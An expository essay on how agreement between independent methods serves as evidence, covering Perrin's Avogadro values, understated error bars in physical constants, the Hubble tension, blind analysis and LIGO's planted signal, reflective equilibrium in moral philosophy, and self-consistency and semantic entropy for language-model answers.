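Agreement between methods that have little in common is better evidence than agreement between language models trained on the same web pages. The best-known example in science is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Around 1900, some chemists still refused to assume that atoms existed because nobody had seen one. Others replied that theories built on atoms, such as the kinetic theory of gases, explained too much to be ignored.

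### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of a substance (about 18 grams in the case of water). Its modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, described how to find it from Brownian movement, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. His grains of resin tended to sink, but collisions with water molecules kept knocking them back up, so the suspension thinned out with height as the atmosphere does. If n<sub>0</sub> grains float at one level and n at a level *h* higher, kinetic theory gives:

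n = n<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−Nmgh/RT</sup>

Here *m* is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *R* is the gas constant, known from ordinary measurements of pressure. Perrin could measure everything except Avogadro's number, *N*. In one series he found 12 grains at the top level for every 100 at a level 90 thousandths of a millimetre lower, which gives *N* as about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

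A completely different method uses radium rather than grains or liquids. Radium gives off alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Physicists counted the particles that a gram of radium emits each second and measured how much helium gas builds up over months. Dividing the number of particles by the number of moles of helium gives *N*. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin listed thirteen values of *N*, some from his own work and some from other people's.

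| Phenomenon | Values of *N*, in units of 10<sup>23</sup> |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Brownian movement (distribution by height, displacement, rotation, diffusion) | 6.83, 6.88, 6.5, 6.9 |
| Scattering of light (by a fluid near its critical point, by the sky) | 7.5, 6.0 |
| Heat radiation from a black body | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity (charge emitted, helium produced, radium lost, energy radiated) | 6.25, 6.4, 7.1, 6.0 |

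If atoms did not exist, these formulas would still produce numbers, but there would be no reason for the numbers to match. Suppose each of the six phenomena would then have given a value within the same tenfold range, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the highest of the six would be no more than 25 per cent above the lowest, as in Perrin's table, is about 1 in 20,000. The tenfold range is arbitrary, but a wider one would make such close agreement less likely. The calculation counts each phenomenon only once because methods in the same row of the table may share an error.

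One objection is that the methods shared theoretical assumptions. All four Brownian values treat a grain as a very large molecule with the same average energy of motion as the molecules around it. If that assumption is wrong, all four values could be wrong. Some of the calculations also used Stokes's law, which gives a liquid's resistance to a moving sphere. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 2009 that Perrin had measured a quantity that kinetic theory needed, but had not proved that molecules exist.

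When critics doubted that Stokes's law held for such small grains, Perrin answered part of this objection by testing the law on the grains themselves. The other methods in the table address more of the objection, since counting helium atoms doesn't depend on how much energy a floating grain has. Every method assumes that matter comes in separate units, but that assumption did not guarantee that the numbers would match.

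One of Einstein's methods at first gave a different number. He calculated *N* from how much dissolved sugar thickens water, and in 1906 he got 4.15 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Jacques Bancelin, who worked with Perrin, then measured how much suspended grains thicken a liquid, and his results contradicted Einstein's formula. Einstein asked a colleague to check the derivation. He found a mistake, and the corrected formula gave 6.56 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If the original formula had given about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> despite the mistake, probably nobody would have looked for it.

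Perrin's table also shows that agreement between methods can leave an error of about ten per cent. Eleven of his thirteen values are above the modern one, and their average, 6.6, is about a tenth too high. The agreement was very strong evidence that molecules exist, but much weaker evidence for the exact number in a mole.

### Error bars that were too narrow

Physicists usually publish a value with an uncertainty of one standard deviation, written σ. If errors follow the bell curve and the uncertainty is right, the true value lies within 2.33σ of the published one about 98 per cent of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old published values with later, better ones. They used a *surprise index*, the share of later values that fall more than 2.33σ from the earlier value, which should be about 2 per cent. When people in psychology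 laboratories give ranges that they are 98 per cent sure contain the true value, it falls outside the range 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists also consistently understated their errors, both in single measurements and in officially recommended values.

The speed of light was one of their examples. The values below come from the philosopher Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar*, and the last column compares them with the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s.

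| Source | Speed of light, km/s | Distance from the modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1σ too low |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4σ too low |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1σ too low |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2σ too low |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1σ too low |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1σ too high |
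| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8σ too high |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | under 0.1σ too low |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0σ too high |

The first and fifth values count as surprises. Anderson's two results look reasonable on their own, but the physicist Raymond Birge combined the early measurements into a recommended value with a much smaller uncertainty, as if their errors were independent. He had also assigned the ± 6 in the first row, after setting aside observations he considered bad. All the observations in that experiment had a spread of about 13 km/s, and using that as the uncertainty would have put the modern value only 1.4σ away.

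The problem extends well beyond the speed of light. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed a bell curve, disagreements of 5σ or more would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons, but in some groups of measurements they were up to 100,000 times as common. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the properties of subatomic particles, describes the history of its own values more favorably, as mostly "a dull progression toward greater precision" with occasional large jumps.

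Part of the explanation is that laboratories can measure their repeatability much more easily than their systematic errors. Taking a hundred times as many readings makes the random part of the error ten times smaller, but it does not reduce the error caused by a faulty mirror. In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), Youden complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

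### How experiments come to agree on a wrong value

Faulty mirrors alone don't explain why the speed-of-light experiments were all wrong in the same direction. In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results that six investigators had obtained using four completely different methods. On average, the results agreed with one another twice as well as expected from their stated errors.

This was a warning that physicists could have noticed without knowing the true speed. If the errors in the first four rows of the table had been independent and as large as stated, the chance of such close agreement would have been about 1 per cent. The results were closer to each other, and further from the true speed, than the stated errors implied. A shared error produces this pattern. The explanation may be innocent, because Anderson made two of the four measurements and the same fault may have affected both.

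Birge blamed the way physicists look for mistakes. In his account, a new apparatus usually has several faults and gives a result far from the accepted value. The experimenter searches for faults and corrects them until the result comes close to that value, then stops searching.

Suppose the true value is 792 and the accepted one is 775. One fault adds 35 to an experimenter's reading and another subtracts 17, so she gets 810. She finds the first fault, corrects it, gets 775 and publishes. She was honest and her correction was right, but the second fault is still there, and the next experimenter has one more reason to trust 775. Sandberg (2016), in *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, describes the same habit in people who write computer models. They look for bugs when a result surprises them, so they seldom find the bugs that move a result towards what they expected.

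Physicists call this the bandwagon effect, and it lasted into the era of particle accelerators. Isaac gives the example of a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, whose measured values before and after 1973 differ by eight standard deviations.

Radar engineers helped correct the accepted value for the speed of light. In the Second World War, British and American forces used radar to locate aircraft, calculating distance from the speed of light and the time a signal took to return. The British engineers found that the recommended speed gave slightly wrong distances, and that a speed about 12 km/s higher removed most of the error. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he compared radar distances with distances surveyors had measured on the ground. Before then, some physicists had taken the low values of the 1930s as a sign that the speed of light was changing.

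Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, discusses whether physicists should put safety before precision by stating wider error bars. But if Birge had stated ± 20, the post-war results would have fallen inside his range, and nobody would have had much reason to look for a mistake. Isaac therefore defends precision, because a narrow claim is easier to contradict. Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, similarly suggests that outlying results may be a sign of healthy progress. Both arguments are more useful to the science than to someone who has to rely on the current value.

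### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the present rate at which the universe expands. A value of 70 km/s per megaparsec means that a galaxy one megaparsec (3.26 million light years) further away recedes 70 km/s faster. Cosmologists measure the constant in two main ways, which give conflicting values.

The first is the *distance ladder*. Astronomers measure the distances of nearby objects by geometry. They use these distances to work out the true brightness of Cepheids, stars whose brightness can be determined from how fast they pulsate. They then use Cepheids to work out the true brightness of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that are visible much further away. Finally, they compare the distances of remote supernovae with the speeds at which their galaxies recede. An error in one step carries over to every later step.

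The second route starts from the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of a characteristic size in this light. Cosmologists calculate that size from their standard model of the universe, called ΛCDM, and measure how large the pattern looks in the sky. They use the two sizes to work out how far the light has travelled, then use the same model to calculate today's expansion rate. If the model is wrong, the result can be wrong even when the measurements are accurate.

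| Method | Hubble constant, km/s per megaparsec |
|---|---|
| Distances in the nearby universe, 2025 | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Microwave background, three experiments combined, 2025 | 67.24 ± 0.35 |
| Galaxy positions and light elements, without the microwave background, 2025 | 68.51 ± 0.58 |
| Delays in light bent by galaxies, October 2026 | 71.1 (+2.4/−2.3) |

The first three values are from *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025). The top two differ by 6.26, with a combined uncertainty of √(0.81² + 0.35²) = 0.88, which makes the difference 7.1σ. *Limits on the size of electron density fluctuations in the early universe* (2026) gives a newer microwave value of 67.26 ± 0.45, which changes little.

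About fifteen years ago the two routes seemed to agree. Cai and Wang (2026), in *The Hubble tension*, recall that one microwave experiment gave 70.5 ± 1.6 and the ladder gave 73.8 ± 2.4, and that the difference of only 1.1σ raised no suspicion. The ladder's value has hardly moved since, while the microwave value has fallen by about three. The earlier agreement therefore depended on wide error bars and did not reveal that one of the measurements, or the model connecting them, might be wrong.

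Like any failed consistency check, the disagreement doesn't show where the mistake is, but it has led people to check both methods much more closely. Casertano and colleagues found that leaving out either Cepheids or the main alternative type of star hardly changed the local value, and that replacing supernovae with other indicators changed it by less than 0.1. So no single indicator is responsible, though an error in the few geometric distances at the bottom of the ladder could still affect many of them. Several telescopes confirm the low microwave value, but Cai and Wang warn that some of these confirmations are less independent than they look, because they borrow calibrations or assumptions from the Planck satellite, whose result they are supposed to check.

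Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, measured the Hubble constant without using the ladder. When a galaxy lies in front of a quasar, a very bright and distant object, its gravity can bend the quasar's light into several images. If the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times, and the delays can be used to calculate the distances. An even sheet of extra mass in front of the quasar would change the calculated Hubble constant but not the pattern of images, so even a perfect fit to the images can't rule it out. The researchers used the motions of stars in the lensing galaxies to estimate this effect. Their result, from 11 quasars, is about 1σ below the local value and 1.7σ above the microwave one, so it doesn't show which is correct.

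The fault may instead be in the model. Very weak magnetic fields in the early universe could have gathered matter into clumps, which would have made hydrogen form sooner. The sound waves would then have had less time to spread, and the microwave route would give a higher expansion rate. Exame's *Por que a expansão do Universo não 'fecha a conta'?* (2026) reports that simulations by Karsten Jedamzik, Levon Pogosian and Tom Abel found some support for such fields, but not enough to confirm them. Data on small details of the microwave background allow little such clumping. According to *Limits on the size of electron density fluctuations*, allowing for clumps reduces the disagreement from 5.6σ to 4.1σ with Planck's older data alone, but only from 6.1σ to 5.8σ once data from two ground-based telescopes are included.

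### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

A cosmologist who knows both values could easily stop looking for errors when her result matches the one she favours. *Blind analysis* prevents this. In a common version, a computer adds a secret number to the result. The team makes its corrections, tests the method and settles every choice while seeing only the altered result. It then removes the secret number and publishes the result, whatever it is. With blind analysis, Birge's experimenter could not have stopped at 775, because she would not have known she had reached it.

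Birrer and colleagues similarly hid their cosmological results from themselves. They chose their main analysis in advance and completed an internal review before revealing the answer during a conference call on 23 September 2026, then published it unchanged. Casertano and colleagues, whose group included competing teams, voted on which methods to use before calculating anything and agreed to publish whatever value came out.

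Blinding removes only one cause of shared error. If everyone uses the same wrong distance for a nearby galaxy, a blind analysis will reproduce the mistake. A blinded team can also still know roughly what to expect from its earlier work, as Birrer and colleagues did, having already published a less precise result in 2025.

### Planting a false signal

Blind analysis doesn't show whether a team would recognise a real signal. Researchers tested this in 2010 at LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, and at Virgo, a similar observatory in Italy. Each observatory uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of its two long arms. At that time, nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly.

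1. The scientists agreed that a small team could secretly add false signals to the detectors, or add none.
2. On 16 September 2010 that team moved the detectors' mirrors very slightly, imitating the wave that two dense stars or black holes would produce as they spiralled together.
3. Within minutes, software picked out the event. The collaboration alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes towards the apparent source, near the constellation Canis Major. People began to call the event the "Big Dog".
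4. Analysts worked out how often noise alone would produce something similar. They shifted one detector's data in time against another's, so that any remaining match had to be accidental, and counted the matches. They estimated about one such false alarm in 7,000 years.
5. Over several months the collaboration argued about the evidence, checked the instruments and wrote a paper announcing a detection.
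6. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in California, the secret team revealed that it had planted the signal.

A planted signal works like a seed question for a whole organisation. The test showed that the instruments, the software and several hundred cautious people could together turn a signal of this kind and strength into a claim, which in medical terms is evidence about sensitivity. But by the formula for unbroken records, one success in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5 per cent. The scientists had noticed an earlier planted signal, in 2007, but had not been confident enough to claim it. LIGO also openly adds many false signals to its data. These give a much better estimate of how often the software finds such signals, but they do not test how people behave when they think a signal may be real.

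The exercise was almost no test of specificity, since a team that finds a planted signal may also mistake noise for a wave. It also couldn't show that gravitational waves exist, or that real ones move the mirrors the way the secret team did. That team had calculated its false wave from the same theory of gravity that analysts used to search for real ones, so a real wave with an unexpected shape might still have gone unnoticed. When LIGO detected its first real wave, on 14 September 2015, the first program to flag it didn't look for a particular shape. The scientists then had to make sure that nobody had planted the signal.

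The sociologist Harry Collins had raised a more general difficulty in 1985, after studying a dispute over gravitational waves. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built bars and found nothing. Collins argued that physicists must judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, but they need a good detector to know whether the right result is "waves" or "no waves". He called this the *experimenters' regress*. Weber's critics tried to escape it by feeding artificial pulses into their bars and showing that the bars could detect them. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the pulses, an objection that also applies to planted signals.

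Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied in 1994 that the critics had other good grounds for rejecting Weber's claim. They had found an error in his computer program that created false matches between detectors. Weber had also reported matches between his data and another group's recordings that he believed were simultaneous, but because of a confusion over time zones they were four hours apart. Scientists could tell that these matches could not have come from gravitational waves without knowing whether such waves exist. Collins maintained that such arguments persuade scientists but don't force them to agree, and Weber never gave in. But the waves that LIGO eventually detected were far too weak for his bars to have registered.

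## Moral and philosophical intuitions, which have no later outcome

Physicists eventually built detectors good enough to show that gravitational waves exist, but no detector can show whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Philosophers who work on such questions usually treat intuitions about particular cases, often invented ones, as evidence for or against general theories of justice, knowledge or free will. They have a standard procedure for deciding which intuitions to keep, but critics doubt that it brings anyone closer to the truth.

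### Making judgements and principles fit

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s, using rules of logic as his example. People give up a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) quotes his phrase for this, "mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences". John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the result *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's principles and judgements agree after she has revised both.

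Rawls wanted people to start from *considered judgements*, which they make when little is likely to distort their thinking. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person must be reasonably well informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgements made hesitantly or with little confidence.

Suppose Julia believes people should always do whatever saves the most lives. She considers a case called Switch, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Her principle implies that she should divert it, and she agrees. In a second case, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Her principle implies that she should push him, but she is sure this would be wrong.

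Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that a person at this point can ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the principle, or allow cases to depart from it somewhat. Julia changes her principle to the doctrine of double effect, which in this version holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas the five in Switch would survive even if the sidetrack were empty.

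She then thinks of a third case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. This feels less bad to her than pushing, but her new principle treats the two alike. She can't see why touching the victim should matter, so this time she changes her judgement, and her principle now fits all three cases.

Julia has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. To reach a *wide* one, she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from science and other parts of philosophy. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argues that people recoil from pushing someone because their ancestors evolved among violence at close quarters, while railway switches are too recent to have shaped human emotions. If Julia finds this convincing, she may stop trusting the judgement about Push that made her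 change her principle, and go back to the principle of saving the most lives.

A background theory strengthens her view only if it has some independent support. If she defends the doctrine of double effect with a theory that nobody may use another person as a tool, but believes that theory only because she judges that pushing the hiker is wrong, she has counted one judgement twice. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to rest, at least in part, on different judgements from those that support the moral principles.

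Rawls's condition about confidence is more controversial. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two principles that give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone accepts all ten verdicts of the first principle with little confidence, and one verdict of the second with complete confidence. Under Rawls's condition, the ten uncertain judgements don't count, so the second principle wins by one to nothing. If complete confidence counted as 1 and little confidence as 0.2, the first principle would win by 2 to 1. Knight concludes that people should give uncertain judgements less weight instead of discarding them. In Koriat's experiments, students were surest of popular answers, whether or not those were right. If moral confidence works similarly, Rawls's condition will also tend to favour judgements that are common among people with the same upbringing.

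### The telescope argument

Reflective equilibrium "is simply a familiar kind of standard scientific method with a new name", according to Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*. Scientists also adjust a theory to fit their observations and sometimes reject an observation that doesn't fit. But they can check the instruments that produce the observations, and Cummins argued that philosophers have no useful way to do this with intuitions. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, which appeared in 2024, sets out his argument in detail. In outline it runs:

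1. An instrument earns trust when people check it against something they know independently. When critics asked whether the mountains on the moon were a flaw in Galileo's telescope, the proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance.
2. Intuitions need a similar check. Other people's intuitions can't provide it, even if those people are experts, because nobody has checked theirs either. Cases on which everyone already agrees are no use as a test.
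3. The only thing that could provide the check is a fully developed theory of the subject that doesn't itself depend on intuitions.
4. Anyone who had such a theory could use it to answer every question about the subject.
5. Intuition is therefore useless, because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

Eyesight and memory would fail the test in the first two steps, because of the circularity that Alston described. An optician who checks a patient's eyes with a letter chart relies on her own eyes to read it. This suggests that Cummins asked too much.

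The philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out that people can use one sense to check another, while intuition doesn't seem to divide into separate kinds that could do the same. Irikefe replies, correctly, that nobody has independently checked touch or hearing either. But sight and touch work in different ways and could easily have contradicted each other about the shape of a table, so their agreement is evidence that both are reliable, much as the agreement among Perrin's thirteen values was evidence for molecules. The comparison with perception shows that a source can deserve trust without passing Cummins's test, but it gives no particular reason to trust moral intuitions, since a crystal-ball gazer could make the same comparison.

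Proofs or evidence can test some philosophical intuitions, which step 3 leaves out. BonJour claimed that agreement between witnesses is evidence even when each witness's testimony is worthless on its own, but this turned out to be false under the standard definition of independence. Surveys can test a philosopher's intuition about how people ordinarily use the word "know". But no proof or survey of this kind shows whether pushing the hiker is wrong.

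Step 4 fails if people can check part of a subject without a theory of all of it. The philosopher Edouard Machery notes that people could check Galileo's telescope only in part. They could compare its image of a tower with the tower, but not its image of a lunar crater with the crater, and one of Galileo's opponents, Martin Horky, took advantage of this. To trust what the telescope showed of the moon, an astronomer needed some successful checks on earth and a reason to think that it worked the same way when pointed at the sky.

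Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues called this combination *extrapolative calibration* in 2012. They thought philosophers might one day achieve it but so far had only half of what they needed for any one kind of intuition. Everyday intuitions could serve as the successful checks, but nobody had a good account of why their reliability should extend to philosophers' strange cases. There were accounts of why expert or carefully considered intuitions should be reliable in such cases, but nobody had shown a set of these intuitions to be right.

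In 2007 Weinberg made a more modest demand, that people have some way to notice and correct a source's mistakes. People can easily do this with sight. They know that they see badly in the dark, they can touch what they are unsure of, and optics explains why a straight stick looks bent in water. Weinberg argued that people are much less able to notice and correct mistakes in philosophers' intuitions about unusual cases. His demand is harder to dismiss than Cummins's because perception meets it, so accepting it doesn't lead to doubting everything.

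Avner Baz, another critic, argues that everyday mistakes about what someone knows have practical consequences. If a woman wrongly tells a visitor that her colleague knows the door code, the visitor will be stuck outside and will probably complain. When a philosopher misjudges an invented case, the only risk is "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". Philosophers therefore get plenty of practice but little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought a trustworthy intuition needs.

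Irikefe replies that feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. When researchers showed almost 700 American adults photographs of two presidential inaugurations, 15 per cent of Donald Trump's voters said that his, which was half-empty, had the larger crowd, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. This shows that people may ignore what is in front of them when they have a stake in the answer, but not that they can learn equally well when there is nothing to correct them.

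### Irikefe's answer

Irikefe accepts extrapolative calibration as the right standard and argues that philosophers can meet it for some cases. In this view, people judge invented cases with the same abilities they use in daily life to tell what others know or whether an act is cruel. These abilities can extend to new cases, just as a competent chess player can understand a position she has never seen because the board and the pieces are the same. Philosophers should therefore rely on "mundane" cases, which could easily happen in the real world, and be wary of cases about teleported people or creatures made by lightning in a swamp.

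In one everyday case, a man whose wife is late home rings a hospital. It confirms that it has a patient with her name, so he concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people say he doesn't know that his wife is in hospital. Irikefe reports that between about 70 and 90 per cent of people gave this answer in a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages. A 2001 study found that judgements about a similar case differed between cultures, but later researchers could not reproduce the result.

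Such experiments measure how much people's intuitions agree and how stable they are. That may be nearly enough to establish what people count as knowledge, because the answer depends largely on their shared use of the word. Agreement and stability are much weaker evidence about right and wrong. Whole societies once accepted slavery, and few people today would take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

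Using only mundane cases doesn't remove the difficulty either. Switch and Push break no law of nature and could happen on any railway, but judgements about them are unstable. Irikefe allows for this by treating mundaneness as a rule of thumb and using experiments to find which cases produce reliable judgements. An experiment can rule out a case by showing that judgements about it vary with something irrelevant, but it can't show that stable judgements are true.

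### What the order of cases does to philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected others. Philosophers might have been expected to be less easily swayed, since they have thought about these cases for years. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a follow-up designed to give expertise and reflection a better chance of reducing the effect.

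In the second study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects answered an online questionnaire. They each read Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated the action in each scenario from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Case | Average rating if read first | Average rating if read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
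| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Judgments of Switch changed the most. People who had just condemned Push or Drop tended to judge Switch more harshly, so they were more likely to rate both cases the same.

| Share giving both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
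| Either pair, philosophers specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

If there is a fact about whether Push is worse than Switch or equally bad, many of these answers are wrong, even though we don't know which. If Push is worse, the people who gave both the same rating were wrong, about 35 per cent when averaged over the two orders. If they are equally bad, the other 65 per cent were wrong. So at least a third of the participants made a mistake, and by the same calculation so did at least two-fifths of the specialists in ethics. This assumes that people who gave both cases the same rating thought them equally bad, but a seven-point scale may hide small differences.

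Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half. Reflection made them less likely to give both cases the same rating (39 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the other half). But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much as it affected the other half's.

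Expertise made no clear difference. A fifth of the philosophers described themselves as experts on these problems, and two-fifths said they had held a stable opinion before the study, but order affected both groups at least as much as it affected other philosophers. Philosophers appeared slightly less susceptible than non-philosophers in one analysis (p = 0.08), and ethicists appeared more susceptible than other philosophers in another (p = 0.06), but neither difference was statistically significant.

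The same participants also chose between two rescue programmes. In one version, 800 people faced death from a disease, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The certain option has the same outcome whether it is described as "200 people will be saved" or as 600 people dying. In the first such problem they read, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but 32 per cent did when it was about people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

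Some of the results also conflict with the principles people say they hold. On average, participants rated Push at 5.3, Drop at 4.5 and Switch at 3.7, so replacing the push with a trapdoor removed about half of the difference between Push and Switch. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, only about one participant in eight said yes. Different people rated Push and Drop, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but physical contact seems to have influenced judgements more than people think it should. This gives Singer's argument some support.

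General principles may be more stable than judgements about particular cases. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading the cases in one order, and 46 per cent did after reading them in the other order. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

One objection is that people may learn something from the first case that rightly changes their view of the second. This is plausible for someone new to the subject, but 77 per cent of the philosophers already knew these problems. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual methods of ethics and argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. A questionnaire that takes a minute or two per case might not detect this skill. The basic finding still seems sound,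 and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed it.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can treat these experiments as another background theory. Someone who knows about order effects could read the cases in both orders and correct for the difference. But she would still have to decide whether reading Push had distorted her view of Switch or helped her notice something she had missed. Singer objects that a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way is nearly empty.

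### Whether reflection leads people to the same view

If reflection removed errors, people who reflected would be likely to agree more. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, reflection hardly increased agreement. Without instructions to reflect, 54 per cent of participants rated the two cases the same, so two people picked at random would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. Among those told to reflect, the chance was 52 per cent. The two groups had different majority views, but neither majority was large. The experiment tested only about a minute's thought, which is a poor substitute for years of argument.

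Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied a longer process with a computer simulation. Each simulated reasoner began with a rule and met one case after another. When the rule conflicted with an intuition, the reasoner resolved the conflict in one of the ways open to Julia. The researchers made sure that every reasoner reached an equilibrium, but different reasoners often reached different ones. This could happen even when they shared, for example, the same starting rule or the same intuitions.

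Suppose Julia's brother Karim starts with the same principle and judgements as she does. When he comes to Push, he keeps the principle and gives up the intuition. He now thinks people should push the hiker and Julia thinks they shouldn't, though both have followed the method correctly.

The simulation shows what the method allows. Real philosophers may do better because, unlike the simulated reasoners, they talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that this contact explains much of the agreement in real communities. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence of truth, because people who have persuaded one another no longer judge independently.

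### Finding the truth or making it

How much all this matters depends on what moral judgements are about. *Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone concludes after reflection. For them, reflective equilibrium is at best a source of evidence, and as with every method based on coherence, making beliefs more coherent need not make them more likely to be true. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that starting out sure of a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. Someone with an unshakeable belief that people ought to kill at random could make all her other beliefs fit it.

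Knight replies that a scientist with an unshakeable false belief could also follow proper procedures and reach absurd results. Someone who has considered many principles and arguments is usually in a better position than someone who has considered none. This claim is reasonable if the arguments tend to expose mistakes. But people judge moral arguments partly by intuition, so a realist who doubts moral intuitions will ask how anyone knows that the arguments expose mistakes.

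*Constructivists* think that the right procedure determines which moral claims are correct. Knight compares narrow reflective equilibrium to writing a grammar, which describes what fluent speakers can do. Such speakers can hear that "cat the sat" is wrong, but it is wrong only because of how people speak. If morality is like this, Cummins's telescope is the wrong comparison, because intuitions do not have to match anything outside the people who have them. Intuitions can still be mistaken, as when a tired speaker accepts a sentence she would normally reject. Similarly, a moral intuition may depend on the order in which a person reads two cases, and hardly anyone thinks that this order should decide whether an act is wrong.

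Constructivists have more trouble with Julia and Karim. If the procedure determines what is correct and both followed it, pushing the hiker seems to be wrong for her and right for him. T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, suggests asking who made the better decision at the point where they diverged. If neither did, he is willing to say that both views are equally justified. A realist can accept that but will add that at most one of the views is true. A constructivist could avoid having two correct answers by specifying the procedure more exactly, for example by saying when a person may ignore an intuition, but Julia and Karim might disagree about that as well.

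## Language-model answers judged by agreement

Asking a person the same question twice reveals little more than asking once, because the person remembers the first answer. A language model can start afresh each time, so an engineer can ask it the same question fifty times and count how often the answers match. The answers may differ because the model builds its text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random.

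Suppose an engineer asks a language model 50 times for the capital of Australia, and 35 of the answers are "Canberra". The engineer takes "Canberra" as the model's answer and 0.7 as its confidence score. Taking the most common answer usually makes a model more accurate than asking it once. Engineers now also use the score to decide which answers to accept unchecked and which questions to pass to a more expensive model.

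### Scoring answers that differ in wording

Matches are easy to count when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method for such answers in *Nature*, called *semantic entropy*. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*, then:

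semantic entropy = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

Suppose we ask a model ten times where a treaty was signed. Six answers mean Vienna (one reads "in the Austrian capital"), three mean Geneva and one means Paris. Grouping the answers by meaning gives an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same city and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all meant Vienna.

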